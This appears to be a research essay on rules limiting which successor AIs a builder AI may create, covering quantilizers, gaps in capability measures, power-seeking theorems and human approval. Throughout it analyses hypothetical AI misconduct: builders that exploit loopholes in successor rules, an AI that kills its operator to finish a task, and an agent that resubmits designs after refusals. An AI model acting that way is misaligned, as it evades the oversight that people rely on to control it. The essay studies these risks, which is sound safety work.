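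By the theorem, if a truthful AGI X creates a truthful AGI Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then |X| > |Y|. Informally, the proof goes as follows.

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints the same list. X doesn't have to run P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation. P is then a notation too, by definition, and X knows this as well.
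4. The rank of P is the smallest ordinal greater than every rank on Y's list, which is |Y|. Since X knows that P is a notation, |X| is greater than the rank of P, and so |X| > |Y|.

If "stronger" meant a higher level on this measure, the rule would permit every successor that the builder made alone and fully understood. But a lower level does not necessarily make a successor less dangerous, because the measure counts anything X could work out in an eternity, even if Y could work it out in a second. Alexander points out that Y may run so much faster than X that X could never simulate it, and that Y may be better at solving problems. A successor could score 100 in all four domains of the running example and still have a lower level than its builder.

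If each AGI in a line creates the next one alone, knowing its code and knowing that it is truthful, then each has a lower ordinal level than its creator. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the line must eventually end. This doesn't usefully limit the line's length either, because a line that starts at level ω can drop to level one million at the next step and continue for a million more steps.

AGIs can get around the theorem by working together. Suppose X and X′ each write half of Y and keep their halves secret from each other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows all its code, so step 2 fails and Y may rank above both. But if a single AGI created both X and X′ and could infer Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y must still rank below that AGI. Such an AGI therefore gains nothing on this measure by splitting the work between two of its own successors, but it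 might by working with an AI it didn't create.

Alexander argues that copying is not a counterexample to the theorem. A copy has the same level as the original, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because X can't know that its copy is truthful. If X knew that, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for idealized agents.

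Alexander compares the idealizations to a frictionless plane in physics. The agents have unlimited time, draw every logical conclusion from what they know and never believe anything false. The proof also assumes that Y wakes up in an empty room, so it leaves out whatever Y later learns from the world. A system like E would get its strength from that learning. Today's language models make false statements, so no builder could know that one was truthful. In practice, a builder can also learn little about a neural network's abilities from its code. An agent in PostTrainBench has all the parameters of its trained model on disk, but it still has to run the test to find out how good the model is.

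## How a mild optimizer responds to gaps in the definition

Every definition so far leaves a gap. Under the every-domain rule the gap includes D, under an average it includes C, and under a compute budget it includes almost any small specialist. How much this matters depends on how the builder chooses its plans. The argument that a mild builder will make use of a gap goes like this:

1. The definition of "stronger" fails to cover some dangerous successors.
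2. Plans that build one of them rank near the top for the builder's goal.
3. The base distribution gives those plans more than a negligible probability.
4. Mild selection among high-ranking plans doesn't screen them out.
5. So the builder will sometimes build one.

The example systems establish premise 1. For a maximizer, the argument requires only a strong version of premise 2, because a maximizer takes the best plan it can find, however unusual.

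### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why patching a maximizer's goal tends to fail. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and the AI plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it starts looking for a new one. After further penalties, it plans to build a separate machine that hands out heroin, then to pay people to hand it out, then to run an advertising campaign. Each time, the AI changes its plan only about as much as it needs to avoid the penalty.

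Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The AI searches for plans that meet some criterion, so blocking one plan can lead the search to a similar plan that meets it too.
- The space of plans is too rich for anyone to describe everything close to the blocked plan. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, we can check every square and confirm that no other square works like the centre.
- People can't state exactly what they value in that space. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch its play position by position.

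A maximizing builder under a successor rule meets all three conditions. It maximizes, it can choose from a very rich space of computer programs, and its rule uses "stronger" only as a stand-in for "dangerous". If the rule forbids successors that trail the builder by up to 5 points in their weakest domain, the builder makes one that trails by 6. Arbital concludes that an AI should work from a list of approved kinds of plan instead of a list of forbidden ones.

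In a comment below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the problem was real but took it as a reason not to build such systems at all. He thought sensible designers wouldn't tell an AI to maximize something and then rule out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looked "totally doomed". According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. Christiano favoured designs that act on human approval, but the reply predicted that these would turn out to maximize somewhere once someone specified them in detail.

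Christiano's objection is a good reason not to rely on a successor rule to contain a maximizer. It has less force against combining the rule with a quantilizer, which doesn't maximize. But a quantilizer still ranks plans by an explicit utility function, so we need to work out how a gap in the definition affects it.

### The same gap with a maximizer and a quantilizer

Suppose the builder samples from the top 1% of plans (q = 1%), weighted by the base distribution. If plans that build a dangerous successor make up 0.8% of the base distribution and all rank in that top 1%, the builder chooses one with probability 0.8/1 = 80%. A rule that excludes nine-tenths of these plans by weight leaves a base probability of 0.08%, so the chance of a dangerous successor falls to about 8%. A maximizer still builds a dangerous successor every time if its best remaining plan is one of the dangerous plans the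 rule misses.

When the rule blocks a plan, a maximizer moves to the next-best plan, which is often similar to the blocked one. A quantilizer extends its selection further down the ranking and adds plans in proportion to their base probabilities. In this example, all the plans it adds are harmless.

| Base rate of dangerous plans | Rule | Quantilizer (q = 1%), one choice | Quantilizer, 100 independent choices | Maximizer, one choice |
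|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | none | 80% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.8% | catches nine in ten | 8% | 99.98% | 100% |
| one in a million | none | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| one in a million | catches nine in ten | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the maximizer's best permitted plan is always dangerous. If the dangerous plans that the rule misses have a total base probability of g and outrank everything else, the quantilizer chooses one with probability g/q, capped at 1. When g = 0.08%, a quantilizer with a q of 0.08% or less is no safer than the maximizer.

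The order in which the builder filters and selects plans matters too. The 8% figure assumes that it discards forbidden plans before picking the top 1%. If it instead draws from the original top 1% and redraws whenever the rule forbids the result, it is choosing only from the permitted plans in that 1%. These are 0.2% harmless plans and 0.08% dangerous ones, so the chance of a dangerous successor is 0.08/0.28, or 29%. Redrawing has the same effect as lowering q to 0.28%.

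The protection weakens as the agent makes more choices. With an 8% risk per choice, a dangerous successor becomes more likely than not after nine choices. With a risk of one in 10,000, this takes about 6,900 choices, which an agent making one choice a minute would reach in less than five days.

The factor 1/q can also compound across choices when an agent quantilizes afresh in each episode. Suppose an agent could build the team of four specialists, each harmless alone, over four separate episodes, and that in each episode the plan to build the next specialist has a base probability of 0.1% and ranks in the top 1%. The base distribution produces all four with probability 10⁻¹². A quantilizer with q = 1% builds each with probability 10%, and all four with probability 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred million times as likely. The agent can avoid this by making a single draw that fixes all its later behaviour,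 but it then needs a trusted distribution over entire courses of action.

### Whether building a successor serves the goal

An intuitive argument supports Premise 2. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that can improve itself probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a related result that covers quantilizers. In its simplest example, Pac-Man either dies to a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them because two of the three outcomes require survival. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements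 of any utility function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The result holds for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that minimizes utility.

If the three outcomes have equal base probabilities and q = 2/3, a quantilizer picks at random between the best two. It is certain to survive in two of the six assignments and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival.

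A builder with a capable successor can bring about more outcomes than it could alone, which seems to support premise 2. But Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes that the base distribution makes every option equally likely, which leaves out the feature that is supposed to make a quantilizer safe. Suppose instead that death has a base probability of 98% and the two fruits have 1% each, with q = 50%. Pac-Man then dies at least 96% of the time under all six assignments. Similarly, a base distribution in which building a successor is very rare can make a quantilizer unlikely to build one, whatever its goal is.

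Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems prove less than they appear to, even for maximizers. Thorstad criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and others, but expects many of the criticisms to apply to later theorems too. One criticism is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so we learn little from what it would do under most rearrangements of that goal. Another is that the theorem relies on counting outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem, most goals would then favour entering this "Dreamland". Either the shutdown problem is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the new states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start. The number of outcomes that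 a successor makes possible also depends on how someone chooses to divide them up.

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but says it may have limited value for prediction.

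These criticisms weaken any general claim that AI systems will try to take over, but the argument about gaps depends on a much weaker claim. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, regardless of how large the differences are. In the pink car example, two careful coats of paint have an expected utility of 0.98, so a maximizing helper can add only about 0.02, but that is enough to rank it first. Premise 2 holds whenever a successor would do the job slightly more reliably than ordinary methods and the utility function leaves out whatever else the successor might do.

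### How often the base distribution builds successors

For a quantilizer, most of the argument therefore depends on premise 3. A base distribution that imitates people gives no weight to some plans, such as removing its own mildness, because people can't edit their own source code and so provide no example to imitate. But people do fine-tune models, start up existing ones and write programs, all of which count as building a successor, and a machine-learning engineer does these things much more often than an accountant.

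*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer in practice by drawing several plans from a language model trained only to imitate text, then picking from the best of them. Such a model reflects what people write, and people write about building powerful AI much more often than they build it.

The successor rule can also change the base rate. Arbital notes that when a law bans a profitable strategy, people usually switch to a similar one that barely complies. If the designers collect their examples from people working under the successor rule, those examples will include ways around it. If this raised the base probability of the gap from 0.08% to 0.4%, the chance of a dangerous successor in the example would rise from 8% to 40%.

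It is also hard to confirm that dangerous plans are very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is dangerous, testers would have to examine about three million random plans and find no dangerous ones. They would also have to tell from each plan whether the successor it describes would be dangerous.

Even a correct and extremely low rate of harmful actions may not be enough for safety if the task is hard. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes an AI that must place N bricks in a row to make a tower. At each step, it does nothing with probability about ½, places a normal brick with probability ¼, or places a wobbly brick with probability ¼. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the human operator and also places a normal brick. The operator, if alive, knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. The AI behaves like a quantilizer that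 accepts only successful plans. It picks at random among the sequences that complete the tower, weighted by their original probabilities.

Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, so the chance that a random step is acceptable doubles from ¼ to ½. Each remaining step then doubles the weight of sequences in which the AI kills the operator. By Kwa's formula, the AI kills the operator about 0.005% of the time for a 50-brick tower, 60% for 65 bricks, and more than 99% for 75. If the operator doesn't mind wobbly bricks, killing them brings no lasting advantage, and the risk stays negligible until the tower has roughly 10²⁰ bricks.

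A strong successor is like the button in the first version because it makes every later step easier. Kwa gives the example of an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers.

None of this violates the quantilizer's guarantee. Completing a 75-brick tower by chance is so unlikely that the AI is effectively using a q of about 10⁻⁴², so the guarantee allows a harmful action to become up to 10⁴² times as likely as under the base distribution. An AI that kept q at 1% would be safe, but it would almost never finish the tower. The low risks in the bottom half of the earlier table therefore apply only to jobs that random draws from the base distribution already complete reasonably often.

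Designers can take advantage of this by giving the builder good tools and clear instructions, which make the job easier. If a large share of ordinary plans succeed, designers can set q to 40%. Even without a rule, the builder would then choose one of the original dangerous plans (0.8% of all plans) 2% of the time instead of 80%.

### Whether quantilizing screens out hard optimizers

Premise 4 conflicts with the claim that quantilizers are reflectively stable, meaning that they approve only of successors that are also mild. The claim depends on the assumption in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* that the expected value of |U − V| under the base distribution is at most some small number ε, where U is the agent's utility function and V is the true one.

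Suppose that plans with a total base probability of b would each build an optimizer that makes the true result at least L worse than U predicts. These plans alone contribute at least bL to the average error, so bL ≤ ε and b ≤ ε/L. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which gives

chance of choosing one of these plans ≤ ε/(qL)

With ε = 0.1, L = 1,000 and q = 1%, the chance is at most 1%. The algebra is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumed value of ε. If 0.8% of base plans build a successor that causes 1,000 units of unforeseen harm, the average error is at least 8, and a designer who assumed that ε was 0.1 was wrong. Showing that the bound holds would require showing that base plans rarely build harmful optimizers, which would contradict premise 3.

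The bound also limits harm, but it doesn't favour mild successors. Suppose the base distribution gives a probability of 0.4% each to building a successor that quantilizes and building one that maximizes, and that both plans rank in the top 1%. With q = 1%, the builder chooses each with probability 40%. With q = 0.4%, it always chooses whichever ranks higher, which is usually the maximizer. So a quantilizer isn't reflectively stable in the strict sense, even if the bound makes harmful successors rare.

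Designs that optimize a little harder than a quantilizer are more likely to choose a dangerous plan. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes a range of designs between quantilizing and maximizing, including one that multiplies each plan's base probability by how far its utility exceeds a cutoff. If the dangerous plans in the original example exceed the cutoff by three times as much as the harmless plans in the top 1%, the probability of choosing a dangerous plan rises from 80% to 92%.

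Quantilizing is also closely related to limiting an AI's output. Picking one option out of 1/q takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 1% and about 20 for q = one in a million. Under one condition, a quantilizer does as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its plan, up to a fixed number of extra bits.

The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a long list of plans that a fixed random-number program draws from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q entries is in the top fraction q, so such a plan almost certainly appears within a few times 1/q entries. The optimizer can specify it by its position on the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The quantilizer can also match an optimizer limited to n bits if the base distribution gives each of the 2ⁿ possible messages a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with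 a q that small will choose the best message or something equally good.

Quantilizing can add something to the older idea of restricting what an AI can output. It would add nothing if the base distribution favoured whatever is short to describe, but a distribution based on human behaviour doesn't have to. For example, seven bits are enough to select "Start the maximizer" from a menu of 128 commands. An optimizer limited to seven bits of output will still select that command if it is the best option, whereas a quantilizer will rarely do so if people almost never would.

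The equivalence also shows roughly how strict an output limit on successors would have to be. Ten arbitrary letters carry 47 bits, which corresponds to a q of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a successor that can freely choose even one ten-letter password is not very mild by this measure.

### Whether an AI would avoid stronger successors anyway

The builder might have its own reasons to leave the gap alone. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people do, because the new system may not share its goals. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a better successor with the same reward function, but the successor finds it more efficient to cast clips in moulds and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a dangerous failure.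 Copying the reward function doesn't prevent this, since the goals an AI learns are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Planning to undo a bad change afterwards doesn't help either because, as Salib points out, a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep the new ones.

According to Salib, whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI systems, recognizing the risk of self-improvement, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib considers it most likely that AI systems will recognize the risk first, then learn to improve themselves, and learn to align their successors last. They would then put off improving themselves until they had solved alignment. Three of the orders lead straight to unlimited self-improvement, but in all three, AI systems learn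 alignment before they recognize the risk. If alignment were that easy, Salib argues, people would probably have little trouble with it either.

A mild builder ranks building a successor lower if the successor might have other goals. In the pink car example, building a maximizer has an expected utility of 0.9999. If there is a chance r that the maximizer has other goals and never paints the car, this falls to 0.9999 × (1 − r). Once r exceeds 2%, the plan ranks below two careful coats of paint, and neither the 0.1-quantilizer nor the 0.01-quantilizer will choose it. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may still accept it until r reaches 5%. Training is so unreliable at present that 2% seems a low estimate of r, so this effect could provide real protection on easy tasks. On a hard task where ordinary plans usually fail, the builder would tolerate much more risk.

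There is little evidence on what AI systems would choose. Salib predicted that progress would level off at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". At the time, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research. Agents in PostTrainBench have since trained other models, but people chose the task and the models they trained were much weaker than the agents, so we can't infer from the results whether an agent would build something stronger on its own initiative.

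Salib's argument also covers the gaps poorly. It concerns general systems with goals of their own and leaves out narrow tools with no awareness of their situation, which could include a specialist like C. Salib regards faster hardware as a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve itself. Salib considers copies a threat when each AI cares only about what it does itself, since every copy is then a competitor. A builder whose goal is that some car be pink does not compete with its copies. If it copies itself and removes the copy's mildness without further training, the copy will probably keep the same utility function, including any mistakes in it. The builder then has little reason to fear the copy, even though people have reason to fear it.

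## Rules for the unclear cases

A capability index needs one set of domain weights, and another reasonable set may reverse which of two models counts as stronger. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined a public leaderboard that scores 4,576 language models on six benchmarks. When they chose the weights at random, the top-ranked model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark. The writers of a successor rule could allow a range of weights instead of defending one set, and decide separately what to do when weights within that range give different answers.

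### A range of weights

Let W be the set of allowed weightings, and let I_w(X) be the weighted average of X's scores under weighting w. As before, A is the builder.

- X is *certainly stronger* than A if I_w(X) ≥ I_w(A) for every w in W, and I_w(X) > I_w(A) for at least one.
- X is *possibly stronger* than A if I_w(X) > I_w(A) for at least one w in W.

A successor is *unclear* if it is possibly but not certainly stronger. The idea comes from welfare economics. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only two extremes, in which different people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Many degrees of comparability lie between them. For example, we don't need an exact scale of welfare to say that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained.

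The rules from earlier sections are special cases. Suppose W contains every weighting, including those that put all the weight on one domain. A successor that is at least as good as the builder in every domain has at least as high an average under any weights. Conversely, a certainly stronger successor can't be behind in any domain, because a weighting that counts only that domain would put it behind overall. "Certainly stronger" therefore means "dominates", and the every-domain rule forbids exactly these successors. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove this equivalence in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. By the same reasoning, a successor is possibly stronger exactly when it is ahead in at least one domain, so the any-domain rule forbids exactly the possibly stronger successors. If W contains a single weighting, the rule is an ordinary index and no successor is unclear.

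If each of the four weights must lie between 0.1 and 0.7, there are infinitely many possible weightings. We only have to check the extreme ones, because a weighted average reaches its highest and lowest values there. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, show how to list them for any number of domains. In this case there are four, each with 0.7 on one domain and 0.1 on the other three. The builder scores 60 under all four.

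| Successor | Weights from 0.1 to 0.7 | Result | Weights from 0.2 to 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (70, 70, 70, 70) | 70 | certainly stronger | 70 | certainly stronger |
| C (99, 20, 20, 20) | 27.9 to 75.3 | unclear | 35.8 to 51.6 | not stronger |
| D (95, 95, 95, 55) | 67 to 91 | certainly stronger | 79 to 87 | certainly stronger |
| E (50, 50, 50, 50) | 50 | not stronger | 50 | not stronger |

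The wider range handles D better than the every-domain rule. It also flags both C and its mirror image (20, 99, 20, 20), which no single weighting can do.

Lowering the maximum weight on domain 1 from 0.7 to 0.4 clears C, although nothing about C has changed. If domain 1 is breaking into computers, the narrower range has cleared a system that is expert at it. As with a single index, the dividing line is a weight of 40/79 on domain 1. Whoever sets the range is therefore making the safety judgment, just as whoever chooses the weights of an index does.

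Foster and colleagues offer a way to see how close such a judgment is. Start from equal weights and mix in a share ε of any other weighting. With ε = 0.2, this gives the range from 0.2 to 0.4, and with ε = 0.6 it gives the range from 0.1 to 0.7. The largest ε at which the original result still holds is

(lead under equal weights) / (lead under equal weights + largest lead the other system has under any weights)

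The builder leads C by 20.25 points under equal weights and trails it by at most 39 under other weights, so the builder stays ahead for ε up to 20.25/59.25, or 34%. People who are less than 66% confident in equal weights should therefore treat C as unclear. D stays ahead of the builder for ε up to 25/30, or 83%.

### Choosing the range

Seth and McGillivray assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each dimension. For a successor rule, people may find it easier to agree about particular systems. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) describes a method for finding every weighting that agrees with people's comparisons of a few reference cases. Suppose people judge that a system scoring (70, 45, 45, 45) is stronger than the builder because domain 1 is so dangerous. The system's weighted average is 45 + 25w₁,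 which is above 60 only if w₁ is above 0.6. Within the range from 0.1 to 0.7, C then scores at least 67.4 and is certainly stronger. But this leaves a weight of at most 0.2 for domain 2, so the rule clears the mirror image of C as not stronger. If domain 2 is dangerous too, one range of weights can't express both judgments, and the rule needs a second range or a cap.

The range also has to suit the number of domains. With forty domains, a minimum weight of 0.1 is impossible because the weights would add up to at least 4 instead of 1. A minimum of 0.01 allows a weight of up to 0.61 on any one domain, which is enough to flag the successor that scores 100 in one domain and 58.9 in the other 39. That successor passes under a simple average. But the limits should apply to distinct abilities rather than to every test. Two of the six benchmarks that Sha and Zhao examined had a correlation of 0.96,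 so a minimum weight for each would count nearly the same ability twice.

Noisy scores create more unclear cases. Corrente and colleagues replace each score with an interval and call one option "necessarily" preferred only if it wins under every compatible weighting and every possible score. If each score in the example could be off by 3 points in either direction, the results for the wider range stay the same. If each could be off by 6, all four successors are unclear, because even E might score 56 in every domain while the builder scores 54.

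National statistics give some idea of how often a range of weights settles a comparison. Foster and colleagues tested the Human Development Index, then the average of a country's scores for health, education and standard of living. Among 177 countries in 2004, 69.7% of pairs kept the same order under any weights, and about 92% did when each weight had to be between ¼ and ½. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept their order under any weights, and 20 did under the narrower range. The method settles easy comparisons but leaves many close ones open, which is a drawback here because the rule's hardest cases are successors close to the builder in capability.

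### Forbid, permit or ask

This example has ten domains, with a correlation of ½ between any two, and a builder and successor drawn at random. If all weights are allowed, 9 in 11 successors are unclear. For narrower ranges of weights, we can estimate the unclear share by treating the scores as normally distributed. The last column assumes that the builder makes 50 successors in an afternoon.

| Allowed weight on each of ten domains | Unclear successors | Unclear successors out of 50 |
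|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 82% | 41 |
| 0.05 to 0.55 | about 52% | 26 |
| 0.08 to 0.28 | about 23% | 12 |
| 0.1 (equal weights) | 0% | 0 |

Forbidding every unclear successor is the safest of the three treatments. It also prevents chains of permitted steps, because no permitted successor can raise the average under any allowed weighting. But the builder loses up to 41 programs in an afternoon, most of them probably harmless.

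Permitting unclear cases doesn't restrict the builder, but it allows C, which can then build a successor of its own. If the rule compares each system with its parent and weights range from 0.1 to 0.7, it lets C build (75, 75, 75, 75), because that system scores slightly below C's 75.3 when domain 1 has the most weight. The new system scores 15 points higher than the original builder in every domain. That jump is smaller than the every-domain rule allows, and comparing each system with the original builder instead would prevent it.

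The third treatment is to ask a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same arrangement for AI agents in general: block what is clearly dangerous, approve what is clearly low-risk and send everything else to a human. If each request takes ten minutes to judge, 41 requests take almost seven hours and 12 take two hours.

Real programs may produce fewer requests than randomly drawn systems. A script that scores 100 in one domain and 0 in all the others can beat a builder that scores 60 everywhere only if the script's domain has a weight above 0.6. A maximum weight below 0.6 therefore clears every such script without a request, but unfortunately it also clears a system that is perfect at intrusion and can do nothing else.

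People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had automatic approval, which some users turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person approving an agent's actions is usually also trying to get a job done with it. A successor rule could at least give the requests to someone who isn't waiting for the result.

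Microsoft's answer, which the Singapore Consensus also reports, is to send reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions. Using a range of weights similarly reduces the number of cases sent to reviewers, but fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote rules in advance about which consequences an agent could cause freely, which it had to ask about and which it must never cause. They saw fewer requests to overstep the task than people who had not written rules, but approved more of them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead under their rules. This may be partly because they saw requests only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

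Reviewers should treat a refusal as covering the whole project, and look for earlier refusals before they judge a new request, because a builder may respond to a refusal by submitting another design. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on with a different approach. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of dangerous successors, and the builder submits a new dangerous design after each refusal. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that reviewers approve at least one design passes 50% at the 14th request.

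The builder might be able to learn from the answers and ask less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a series of situations and can either act or ask a mentor what to do. Some mistakes are irreparable, and the agent never sees how risky its actions were. They prove that in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty, an agent either keeps asking at a rate that never falls towards zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class of rules that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor.

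This is encouraging for routine scripts, which resemble one another. Both results assume that if an action is safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one, given a suitable measure of similarity. The text of the code is a poor measure for successors, because a copy of the builder without its mildness may differ from an approved copy by only a few lines. The theorem also applies to an agent that follows the learning procedure faithfully, but a builder that ranks a dangerous plan highly has a reason to classify that plan as familiar.

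### Passing several tests at once

The rule could instead require a successor to pass several different measures. For example, it could combine the equal-weight average with a cap on domain 1. The average alone would allow C, and the cap alone would allow (60, 100, 100, 100), but together they forbid both. A single index often can't replace two separate ones. In a group of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, and proved that no average with positive weights could have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

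Every added test also forbids some harmless systems. If we add a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule forbids even E, which the builder trained wastefully. If each test wrongly forbids 10% of harmless successors and the errors are independent, five tests together forbid 41% of them. If each test misses 20% of dangerous successors, again independently, the five together miss only 0.03%, so the tradeoff looks excellent.

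The second assumption of independence is much less plausible than the first. A copy that lacks the builder's mildness scores the same as the builder on every capability test, so five such tests detect it no more often than one. A successor that deliberately scores badly would also lower its results on all of them. And when several tests block most dangerous plans, the plans that remain are those that pass every test. It is better to combine measures that rely on different evidence, such as test scores, a memory limit and an inspection of the successor's network access, than to add another index computed from the same scores.

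A rule that forbids a successor only when every test flags it would block fewer harmless systems, but it would also allow a specialist like C if it passed just one test.

### Rules that leave out strength

A permitted list names the kinds of successor that the builder may create and forbids everything else. Arbital explains why such a list is easier to get right than a list of dangers. The set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary, but someone who wants to eat safely can keep to foods already known to be harmless. A permitted list might allow programs of fewer than 1,000 lines with no learned parameters or network access. That allows the script that renames files and excludes all the neural networks among the example systems, including E.

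The conditions have to describe what a program can do, because its name or apparent purpose may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A strict list blocks useful new kinds of software until someone adds them, so people will have to request additions. These requests may be easier to judge, since one decision covers a whole kind of program.

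Another option is to require every successor to be mild. This directly rules out hard optimizers, including the copy without the mildness, whatever its scores. *Mild optimization* suggests that building a mild optimizer could count as a mild solution, but building a hard optimizer shouldn't, even if it takes little effort. The requirement must also limit the whole line of successors, because the factor 1/q compounds with each one. If a quantilizer with q = 1% builds another with q = 1%, a harmful action by the second can become up to 10,000 times as likely as if both had followed their base distributions. To keep the combined factor at or below 100, the product of the two values of q must be at least 1%, for example 10% for each.

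Each quantilizer in the line would also need a trustworthy base distribution. Unless the rule exempted hard optimization over harmless choices, it would forbid an ordinary chess engine, which always plays the move it rates highest. The main obstacle is still that nobody can reliably measure how hard a system optimizes. A short list of permitted designs that people have already checked could avoid this problem.

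Authorization rules let the builder make certain successors only with a person's consent. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings on AI safety, would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. The ban also covers building new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The word "similar" is useful because it covers a copy that ties with the builder. But the rule still requires a comparison, and C's abilities are neither similar to the builder's nor clearly greater. Requiring consent for every successor would remove the need to compare, but it would mean 50 requests in an afternoon instead of 41.

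Consent can also depend on the kind of work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a June 2026 document in which Anthropic said it would make its model Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier language models, including work on training pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It planned to apply them without telling users, and withdrew the policy after widespread protests from researchers. A successor rule based on the kind of work would need few approvals and no capability scores, but it could still miss C, since training a small specialist isn't frontier development.

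The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes the same day, doesn't want to slow AI self-improvement but proposed a different restriction for people who do. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier then can't advance, by definition. But a second lab could use the top model to build a better one. The second lab would then have to stop using its new model for frontier work, but the first lab could use that model to build a better one still. The frontier would advance at each step even though both labs followed the rule. The labs would also have to agree on which model was top-ranked, which can depend on how much weight they give each capability.
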